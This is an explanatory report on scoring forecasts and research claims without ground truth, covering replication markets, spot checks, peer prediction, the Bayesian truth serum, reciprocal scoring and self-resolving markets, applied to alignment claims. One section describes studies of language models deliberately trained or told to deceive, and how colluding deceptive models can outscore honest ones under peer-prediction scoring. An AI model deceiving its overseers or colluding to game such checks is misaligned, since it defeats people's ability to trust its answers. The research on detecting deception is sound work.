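The closest large trials come from psychology and other social sciences, where researchers have bet on whether published findings would replicate. Laboratories around the world repeated 28 psychology findings in Many Labs 2, and Forsell and colleagues ran prediction markets on 24 of them. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Participants received tokens to trade contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. After two weeks of trading, the final price was on the correct side of 50% for 18 of the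 24 findings. The average survey answer from the same people was right for 16.

The replications took far longer than expected, so the organisers paid participants according to the final prices. Lehmann reports that no participant objected, but notes that this is not evidence that such markets work without outcomes, because they traded believing that real results would decide their pay. If organisers did this regularly, traders would learn to predict the final price instead of the replication result.

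Gordon and colleagues pooled four of these projects and found that markets predicted 73% of 103 outcomes correctly. The markets were too optimistic, with an average price of 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap, with an average price of 70% and a replication rate of 57%. The correlation between prices and outcomes was weaker, at 0.43 compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. They concluded that a replication is much more informative than a forecast of one.

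### SCORE

Participants in those markets expected a replication attempt for every finding. SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, came closer to a random audit. One of its teams, Replication Markets, collected forecasts on 3,000 claims in monthly rounds of about 300, mostly between mid-2019 and mid-2020. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the plan to repeat about 100 of the studies with new participants and check another 100 claims against existing data. The team didn't know which claims these would be. Contracts on claims that nobody repeated would pay nothing.

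Dividing the prize money among only the claims that resolved scaled up the reward for each one. Each round had about $9,000 for its markets, or $30 per claim, but the organisers expected only ten claims per round to resolve, so the prize money for each of those was about $900.

Sampling reduced the number of replications, but traders still had to forecast every claim. In the first round, they made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six per claim, compared with an average of 76 per finding in the four earlier projects.

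Liu, Gordon and colleagues also worried that people would lose interest while waiting a year for results, so they awarded monthly prizes for survey answers. They scored the answers with surrogate scoring, the correction for fallible judges, using other forecasters' answers in place of a judge's verdict. The pandemic delayed the replications, and the programme did not publish its main findings until April 2026, about six years after most of the forecasts.

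*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares the forecasts with 37 replications, just over 1% of the claims. Replication Markets classified 73% correctly, and repliCATS, a team that used structured group discussions, classified 68% correctly. For both teams, a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of ranking above one that didn't. In April 2026, the Center for Open Science reported success rates of 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS on each team's best measure. With 37 replications, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so these figures give no reason to prefer either method.

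Forecasters predicted the overall replication rate well. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that in August 2019, before seeing any individual claims, forecasters predicted on average that 49% would replicate. In the end, 49% of 164 papers replicated, although *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 55% when all 274 claims are counted separately.

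Computers did worse than people at predicting which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems couldn't distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports some progress in a separate public contest. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the second, all 15 teams beat it, counting only each team's best model.

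### Spot checks or peer prediction

A scorer who tests only a sample still has to decide what to pay forecasters for the untested claims. One option is peer prediction, which bases each forecaster's payment on how their answers relate to other people's. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that a flat payment can make honest work worthwhile with fewer tests than peer prediction needs.

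Their main example is students marking one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or, with almost no effort, glance at its length and grammar. Students who only glance all see the same thing, so they can agree perfectly without having read the essay.

Suppose the effort of reading carefully is worth 1 point to a student, and a careful mark earns 10 points more than a shallow one when a teacher checks it. If every unchecked mark earns the same number of points, the teacher needs to check only 10% of marks to make careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other students do. Now suppose an unchecked mark earns 4 points only when it matches a classmate's. The marks are pass or fail, careful readers are right 90% of the time, and a glance reveals nothing about quality. Two careful readers agree 82% of the time, while two students who glance always agree. The teacher then has to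 check 16% of marks before a careful class does as well as a shallow one, and 25% before a student gains by reading carefully when nobody else does.

Experts judging alignment claims could take the same shortcut by relying on the authors' reputation. Someone who studied the probe and found a flaw would then lose money for disagreeing.

Gao and colleagues show that their result covers every general-purpose peer-prediction method they knew of, though for some methods only with a symmetric scoring rule. They assume that the trusted checks are unbiased, that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answers, and that the organiser doesn't care how large the rewards are, which suits marks or points better than money. They had also used spot checks with flat rewards in a large class over three years, and reported that the system worked well.

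Comparing people with each other still helps in some cases. De Alfaro and colleagues independently proposed arranging students in layers, where the teacher checks only the top layer and each lower layer is scored against the one above. Honest marking is then the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough incentive, but students have to know which layer they are in. The proof also accounts only for the number of checks, not how long they take, and Replication Markets added its monthly prizes because its checks were so slow.

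### When AI agents run the tests

Cheaper tests would remove much of the need for sampling. Chen and colleagues reported rates of $150 an hour for a researcher and $4 for an agent. At those rates, a 40-hour test of one claim would cost $6,000 with a researcher and $160 with an agent. A $60,000 budget would pay researchers to test 5% of 200 claims, while agents could test all 200 for $32,000. Testing every claim instead of 5% would reduce the penalty needed to deter a detectable overclaim from 20 times the gain to just over the gain.

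*PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents can rebuild the results of AI papers from scratch, and found that people with machine-learning PhDs still did better than the models. By July 2026, Hans and Bilionis had agents replicating scientific machine learning papers claim by claim (*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, 2026). A prompt alone didn't reliably preserve the agents' progress or check that their evidence supported the paper's claims, so Hans and Bilionis added a workflow that records the evidence for each claim.

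Agents can also grade the work, though they make some mistakes. PaperBench's automated grader matched human judgement 83% of the time, according to The Decoder, and replaced reviews that cost thousands of dollars per paper. Surrogate scoring could correct for those mistakes if people rechecked a random sample of the verdicts.

Most automated tests, however, repeat old experiments instead of trying new ones. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) compared eleven systems and benchmarks for automated replication, and only one involved new data. *From Reproduction to Replication* varies how much of a paper's code the agent has to write, but the goal is still to reproduce the paper's own results. SCORE found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a successful rerun is a poor substitute for a test on new data. Refitting the probe to an open model that its authors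 never tried would be more informative than reproducing its published accuracy. Agents will also add to the number of claims, so the share tested may rise much less than the falling cost of a test would suggest.

### Claims that no draw can reach

Sampling saves money on testing, but it doesn't help with claims that can't be tested yet or ever. The probe's three-year claim can't be scored before 2030, and the claim that a deleted model was hiding a goal can't be scored at all. φ is zero for a claim that can never be tested, so no multiplier can restore the incentive.

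Random testing could even make these claims less honest, because authors who expect a test of what their probe does today may describe that carefully but exaggerate what it will do on later models. Registration would at least make this visible, because authors would have to leave the test field blank for the claim about later models.

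## Scoring answers against other people's answers: peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Nobody can test the claim that a deleted model was hiding a goal, but a scorer can ask several reviewers about it and pay each one based on how their answer compares with the others'. The simplest way is to pay reviewers when they agree. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a game that showed two strangers the same picture and rewarded them if they typed the same label, which turned out to be a cheap way to label pictures.

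Paying for agreement discourages people from reporting anything unusual they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, suppose one of the probe's reviewers finds a bug that leaked the correct answers into its training data, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a second reviewer has noticed it. The first reviewer then has a 10% chance of being paid for answering "the probe will fail" and a 90% chance for answering "it will hold", so they can expect to earn more by hiding the bug.

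### How one report changes the prediction of another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed treating each answer as a forecast of somebody else's answer. They had in mind product ratings and academic reviews, including cases where the real outcome arrives too late to motivate anyone. With their numbers, the method would work like this for two reviewers who each test the probe privately:

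1. The scorer assumes that half of such probes are sound. A sound probe passes a reviewer's test 85% of the time, and an unsound one passes 45% of the time. Before anyone reports, each reviewer therefore has a 65% chance of seeing a pass.
2. The first reviewer reports a pass or a fail.
3. The scorer uses Bayes' rule to update the forecast for the second reviewer. A fail lowers the chance that the probe is sound from 50% to 21%, so the chance that the second reviewer sees a pass falls to 0.21 × 85% + 0.79 × 45% = 54%. A pass raises it to 71%.
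4. The second reviewer reports, and the first gets the logarithm of the probability that the updated forecast gave to that report.

The scorer treats the second reviewer the same way, using the first one's report. If the other reviewer is honest, the expected scores are:

| What the reviewer saw | Reports a pass | Reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Fail | −0.76 | −0.69 |

Honesty does better in both rows. After a failed test, the other reviewer is still slightly more likely to see a pass than a fail, so paying for agreement would reward a false report. But a reviewer who saw a fail believes the chance of another pass is 54%, and only an honest report makes the scorer forecast 54%. Since the log score is proper, no other forecast has a better expected score. The reviewer doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. (The 2004 draft misprints the 71% as 0.51, and its rounding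 turns −0.76 into −0.75.)

Miller and colleagues note that the scorer can multiply the scores to pay for effort and add a constant so that nobody owes money. The multiplier may have to be large. In this example, running the test raises a reviewer's expected score by only 0.024 over reporting a pass without running it. If the test costs $500 of the reviewer's time, each point has to be worth at least $20,700. A reviewer who reports a pass would then earn about $18,700 more if the other reviewer agreed than if they didn't.

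### What the scorer has to know

The method works only if the scorer's forecasts match the reviewers' beliefs. Suppose a reviewer thinks 80% of such probes are sound, while the scorer assumes 50%. After a failed test, this reviewer still thinks there is a 66% chance that the other reviewer will get a pass. The scorer will forecast a 54% chance of that pass if the reviewer reports the failure and 71% if the reviewer reports a pass. Because 71% is closer to 66%, the false report has the better expected score, −0.65 against −0.67. So optimistic reviewers would hide failed tests, which are the results most needed in a safety review.

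Lehmann thinks scorers will rarely know the reviewers' starting beliefs or how the reviewers update them. For example, nobody knows what share of probes last three years, as this one is claimed to. The method also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether the probe is sound, which would be false if both reviewers used the same faulty question set.

### The Bayesian truth serum

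Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to score answers without knowing the reviewers' starting beliefs. Everyone answers two questions: what they think, and what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts. The information score for giving answer k is

ln(xₖ/yₖ),

where xₖ is the share of people who gave that answer and yₖ is the average share that people predicted. (The average is geometric: multiply the n predictions and take the nth root.) The prediction score is

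the sum over all answers k of xₖ ln(pₖ/xₖ),

where pₖ is the person's own prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 reviewers say whether the probe will hold or fail, and each predicts that 15% will say "fail". In fact 30% do.

| Answer | Share predicted | Actual share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will fail | 15% | 30% | ln(0.30/0.15) = +0.69 |
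| It will hold | 85% | 70% | ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 |

Everyone's prediction score is 0.3 ln(0.15/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.85/0.7) = −0.07, which brings the totals to +0.62 for "fail" and −0.27 for "hold". An unpopular answer can therefore score higher than a popular one.

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best policy if everyone else is honest. This is because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the probe is sound, and each reviewer will favour it with probability 80% if it is sound and 10% if it isn't. A reviewer who favours the probe expects 76% of the others to favour it, while one who doubts it expects 34%. The average prediction combines predictions from both kinds of reviewer, so those who favour the probe expect the average to be too low for their own view. In a very large group, they expect an information score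 of 0.13 for answering honestly and −0.33 for lying.

This argument requires everyone to start from the same beliefs and to differ only in what they have seen since. People who give different answers should therefore make different predictions, so the table above is unrealistic in having all 100 reviewers predict 15%. A scorer could check whether real data conflict with this assumption, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. The argument also assumes that people don't care what happens to their answers, but reviewers who work for the developer or its rivals probably do.

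### What changes in a small group

Few research claims have 100 qualified reviewers, and with only three, the truth serum can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows this for the same figures of 70%, 80% and 10%. A reviewer who favours the probe expects a score of −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for denying it. With three reviewers, the formula takes each "actual share" from one other person's answer and moves it towards the middle to avoid dividing by zero, so the share can only be one third or two thirds. Even when everybody gives the popular answer, its calculated share is therefore below the 76% its supporters predict.

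Their version works for any group of three or more. To score Ana's answer, the scorer moves Ben's prediction up if Ana favours the probe or down if she doubts it. The prediction moves by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. If Ben predicted 34%, it becomes 68% or 0%. The scorer then treats the result as a forecast of Carla's answer and scores it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If Ana favours the probe, she expects 0.79 for saying so and 0.66 for denying it. She also gets a score for her own prediction of Carla's answer. No score is negative, but the method handles only yes-or-no questions and still requires everyone to have the same starting beliefs.

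### A surprisingly common answer can be false

The truth serum rewards honest opinions even when they are wrong. Suppose a mistaken blog post convinces 30% of the reviewers that the probe will fail, while the rest have never heard of the post and predict that 15% will answer "fail". That answer earns +0.69 whether or not the probe works. And if everyone in a field shares an error and knows that they all agree, everyone gets ln(1/1) = 0, so the scores don't reveal the mistake.

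In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to choose a group's answer. Their method picks whichever answer is more common than predicted, so it would select the answer that the probe will fail, even though 70% of the reviewers think it will hold. In their tests, the method was right more often than majority voting. According to Lehmann, though, several later studies found little or no improvement over simpler methods.

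### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. In the two-reviewer example, honest reviewers average −0.63. They score higher, ln 0.71 = −0.34 each, if both always report a pass without running the test. This uninformative strategy is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer who alone switched to reporting a fail would score −0.62.

People do find such equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game many times. Each player received one of two signals, reported one of two answers and could see what each combination would pay. As Lehmann describes it, the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The comparison puts peer prediction at a disadvantage, because the game was easy to exploit and telling the truth took no effort. Reviewing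 a paper properly takes effort, and a flat fee gives reviewers no reason to make it.

Later methods try to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium by asking each person several questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed paying two people based on how often they agree about the same item, minus how often their answers agree across different items. Two reviewers who pass every probe agree 100% of the time on both measures, so they get nothing. With the numbers above, honest reviewers agree 62.5% of the time about the same probe and 54.5% across different probes, so they get 0.08.

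This method stops reviewers from giving one answer to everything, but they can still rely on the authors' reputation. Suppose half of the probes have authors who work at a famous laboratory, and both reviewers pass only those probes. They then agree 100% of the time about the same probe and 50% across different probes, so they score 0.5, which is six times the score of careful reviewers. Spot checks can catch this, but only on claims that somebody can test.

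### What happens with real respondents

The best-known use of the truth serum is a survey of psychologists about ten questionable research practices, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). One group got a link to Prelec's paper and was told that the scoring rewarded truthful answers with donations to charity. This group admitted to slightly more of the practices than a control group. But the survey also asked how many of the colleagues who had used these practices would admit it, so its designers evidently expected some people to lie. The serum's guarantee that honest answers earn the highest expected score holds only if everyone else is honest.

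Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method", because respondents are told that honest answers will earn them more, but not how the scoring works. Such assurances tend to improve answers. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who actually gave money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had received the assurance. People responded to the promise, but it could have worked just as well with no truth serum behind it. The promise may also be false, since honest answers aren't guaranteed to earn more, and respondents who found that out might stop believing such promises.

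Some studies come closer to testing the scoring itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who received no assurance and saw only their running truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a related method, peer betting, and fully explained the payments to participants. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to get more evidence. Those in the peer betting group did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those who bet on the real answer.

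The truth serum has also produced strange results for long-term forecasts. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used it to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. For Australian oil, predicted rises of 11% to 25% and of 51% or more both got high scores, but a predicted rise of 26% to 50% got a negative one. Scoring against the real outcome could not have put the middle forecast below both of the others. The serum can do so because its formula treats the ranges as unrelated answers.

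Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and does not yet recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business. The evidence is thin, mainly because most methods are too complicated to explain to the people whose behaviour they are supposed to change. Lehmann also argues that the methods should be compared with simply asking people, which mostly works well.

### Language models scored against each other

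AI models make some of this easier. They can answer thousands of questions, and a scorer can read the exact probability that a model gives to a piece of text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use these probabilities to score models without knowing the right answers. In their method, the source is the model being scored, the target is another model answering the same question, and the expert is a third model, possibly much weaker, that predicts the target's answer.

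1. The source and the target each write out an answer with its reasoning.
2. The expert gets the question, along with three earlier questions and the target's answers to them. The scorer records the probability it gives to the target's exact answer.
3. The scorer repeats this with the source's answers included in what the expert gets.
4. The source's score is log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

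If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the source gets ln 3 = 1.10. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 5%, the source gets −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target, and the scorer combines the results across all pairs and experts. The method can also give the experts a log score for their predictions, though this wasn't necessary in the experiments.

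This avoids two problems of the original method. The scorer doesn't have to supply starting beliefs, because the expert's probabilities replace them. And models that all give the same answer earn nothing, because the expert can already predict the target's answer without the source's help.

The first of the paper's two theorems shows that if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This is because an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot add information, so lying cannot raise the score.

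The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that everyone's beliefs come from the same population. Honesty is then nearly optimal, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of models and the number of experts are each at least

[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how far one answer can shift the log-probability of another, and L₀ limits how far apart two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can be. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The main experiments used four models and one expert, so the theorem can't be used to support their results.

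### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the answer key only to check the results. For the training experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Having a model judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

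In tests, using weaker experts often made the scores better at distinguishing honest models from models told to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts less than a hundredth of the models' size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so a helpful answer from the source improves its prediction a lot and a misleading one makes it much worse. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

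The pattern has exceptions. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model competed, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models involved. The 81% result used an expert larger than the models it scored.

Strong judges did better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task from detecting deception. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

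| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because correlations with a yes-or-no outcome usually are. Still, the largest judge beat every expert, and the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. Peer prediction therefore makes most sense when no trustworthy judge is nearly as capable as the models.

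Collusion remains an unsolved problem. The theorems cover only the case where one model lies and the others are honest, and the training experiment had one deceptive model among four. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones if two or three of the four were deceptive. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Copies of one AI system could easily make up most of a panel of AI reviewers, and they might all mislead in the same way without coordinating.

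### From exam questions to research claims

Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but their results show that this can fail if those questions differ from the ones that matter. Across fields within mathematics, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models tended to score higher in the fields in which they were less accurate. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment claims, so an expert chosen for its results on mathematics could rank alignment verdicts at random or in the wrong order.

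Honest answers to a mathematics problem tend to agree because each model can work out the solution separately, but reviewers can't work out whether the probe will still detect false answers in 2030. If they agree, it may be because they have read the same papers or trust the same authors. The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare an honest answer only with distortions of it, not with an answer based on something else that everyone can see. In the two-reviewer example, the mutual information between the reviewers' honest test results is only 0.015. If both reviewers instead judge by whether the authors work at a famous laboratory, it is ln 2, or 0.69.

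The method should carry over best to claims with a long argument that reviewers can check step by step, such as a claim that an experiment supports its conclusion. A reviewer's report of a real error in the argument can help predict what other careful reviewers will write. But the scores only rank answers, so they can't show whether 70% or 90% was the right probability for the claim about the probe.

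A funder could test peer prediction fairly on claims that will resolve within a year. It could randomly assign half the reviewers to a flat fee and half to peer prediction, explain the payments to both groups, and compare their accuracy when the results arrive. If the reviewers paid by peer prediction aren't more accurate, there is little reason to use it on claims that will never resolve.

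## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters: reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring is much simpler than peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum: predict what an independent group of good forecasters will say, and earn more the closer you get. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that will take decades to resolve or never will. It has four steps:

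1. The organiser recruits people with good records on forecasts that did resolve.
2. The organiser splits them into two teams that can't see each other's work.
3. Each team researches and discusses the question, and every member gives a forecast.
4. The organiser pays each member according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

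The scores arrive within days. Because scoring doesn't depend on an outcome, the organiser can also ask directly what an action would change with everything else held equal, which avoids the confounding that affects ordinary conditional forecasts. For example, a panel could estimate the chance that a model would have leaked private data without last year's safety training, even though nobody can observe that outcome.

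### Getting people to do the work

Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each of the three estimates is an equilibrium if everyone gives it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize for everyone.

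Two assumptions remove the lazy equilibria. The first is that one forecaster, Anna, always does the work and the others know it. The second is that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer. The others can then match Anna only by working as hard as she does.

This argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize, though. Under the median rule in step 4, if one member of each 12-person team does the work and the other 11 answer 0, both medians are 0 and the 11 have no reason to change. More than half of each team has to be conscientious, not just one member like Anna.

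Karger and colleagues list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest work, with a remedy for each.

| What a forecaster might do | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias | Recruit people with such strong records that nobody expects a bias |
| Ignore evidence that the other team probably lacks | Use large teams whose members share what they find |
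| Do as little as possible | Recruit people who value their reputation, require visible contributions and hold a contest for the best-argued reasons |
| Agree on answers with a friend on the other team | Keep teams anonymous, monitor how people reason and use more than two teams |

The second remedy depends heavily on team size. Suppose one of the probe's reviewers finds a bug that leaked the correct answers into the probe's training data, and estimates that each person on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. A team of 50 would miss the bug only 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50), but a team of five would miss it 59% of the time. Two teams of 50 require 100 qualified reviewers, and few alignment claims have that many. Anyone on the other team who finds the bug must also convince about half of their colleagues before the team's median moves.

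### A test against real outcomes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, Covid-19 vaccinations in India and the temperature in New York. Participants gave a median and four other percentiles for each. The study randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy against the real outcomes, which the study called Brier scoring. Another competed for the same prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

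The table gives each group's median error in standardised units. Lower is better, and the control group's mean is zero.

| Group | Middle estimate only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring against the truth, and both did clearly better than the control. On the second measure, reciprocal scoring achieved only about two-thirds of the improvement that Brier scoring did, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.03). The gap may be partly an artefact of the second measure, which adds up the squared distance between each of the five percentiles and the outcome. This favours narrow ranges, and a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The Brier group's typical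 ranges were narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

The experiment tested an easier version of the method than the one proposed, because participants didn't predict a group like their own. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which gave them their own reason to be accurate, so participants could reasonably treat the panel's view as close to the truth. Participants also had little chance to collude with the panel. Lehmann points out that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding, and that experts might withhold private information. The ten questions could hardly test whether experts would withhold information, since each came with a link to public data.

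### A trial on Covid policies

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters did predict each other's forecasts. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 options, such as a federal mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The estimated effect of each option was the difference between its forecast and the forecast with no sudden change.

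The teams ranked the options very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of the rankings fit later research. For example, both the forecasters and a European study put bans on large gatherings among the least effective measures. Later studies found weaker support for the forecasters' choice of the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, though the definitions differed.

The two teams agreed closely, but their forecasts of total deaths, the only part anybody could check, were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September, more than the 300,000 that the forecasters had given only a 5% chance of exceeding. So two independent, highly skilled teams can agree closely and still be far off in the same direction,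 although underestimating total deaths doesn't show that they ranked the policies wrongly.

Nineteen participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Seven (37%) said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

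### Letting later forecasters stand in for the truth

A panel that meets today may know no more than the forecasters it scores, but a later panel might know more. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests a chain of five-year markets for questions about 2100. Each market except the last pays out according to the price in the next one, and the last pays out on the actual outcome.

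Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without the real outcome altogether:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If that is 1%, the market attracts 100 forecasters on average.
3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q gets r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].
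4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

Suppose the market gives the probe a 90% chance of still working in 2030, and the reviewer who found the bug moves it to 40%. If later forecasters check the bug and the market closes at 40%, the reviewer gets 0.75. If they dismiss it and the market closes at 90%, the reviewer loses 0.55.

The random ending gives even the last forecaster a reason to be honest. They will get a flat fee, but they don't know that when they forecast, so they face the same incentives as everyone else.

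The last forecast, like a judge's graded verdict, can replace the outcome as long as it is unbiased given what earlier forecasters knew. For example, a reviewer who believes 40% might expect later tests to raise the forecast to 80% with a one-third chance or lower it to 20% with a two-thirds chance, which averages to 40%.

Paying people according to the next forecast would not work. If the next forecaster trusted the reviewer completely, the reviewer could claim 10%, see the next forecaster repeat it and collect 1.76 instead of 0.75. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive to exaggerate disappears when enough people with independent evidence forecast between the reviewer and the final forecast, because one exaggeration then hardly affects the final forecast.

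The number of later reviewers needed depends on how much each one knows. With the pass rates from the two-reviewer example (85% for a sound probe, 45% for an unsound one), the formula gives 31 as enough to guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. With pass rates of 60% and 50%, it gives 295. These are upper limits, so fewer reviewers may be enough in practice, but it would be hard to find even 31 for most alignment claims.

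The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and is indifferent to risk, and that their evidence is independent once we know whether the claim is true. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

A self-resolving market is also easier to manipulate than an ordinary one. If a developer's employee pushes the price in an ordinary market up to 95%, traders who know that is too high can push it back down and profit when the outcome is known. In a self-resolving market, they profit only if later forecasters agree with them.

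### Experiments with self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their design, and Lehmann's 2025 review describes no such test. The existing experiments are weak evidence, and they used simpler markets that paid out according to their own prices, usually the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all expect one another to notice. Their experiment had only six participants, but trading in it looked much like trading in ordinary markets.

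Ahlstrom-Vij ran a larger randomised trial in 2020, in which people traded on the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as the ordinary ones. But Lehmann notes that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have realised that the two kinds of market differed. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found three self-resolving designs slightly less accurate than an ordinary market. None of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the traders may have had no useful knowledge to share.

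*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a self-resolving market for scientists that uses play money. If the market closes at 70%, a random draw with a 70% chance of "true" decides who wins, and the organiser rewards the winners with something of real value. The paper argues that scientists would then share their evidence openly in a chat and trade as if the truth would decide the result, but it doesn't test this with scientists.

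### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to use such scores on questions about AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had published a plan for tournaments of this kind a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The plan pairs each long-range question with a second one about what other forecasters will say, so people get feedback in days instead of decades. They advised treating scores on the second question as an imperfect substitute and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes.

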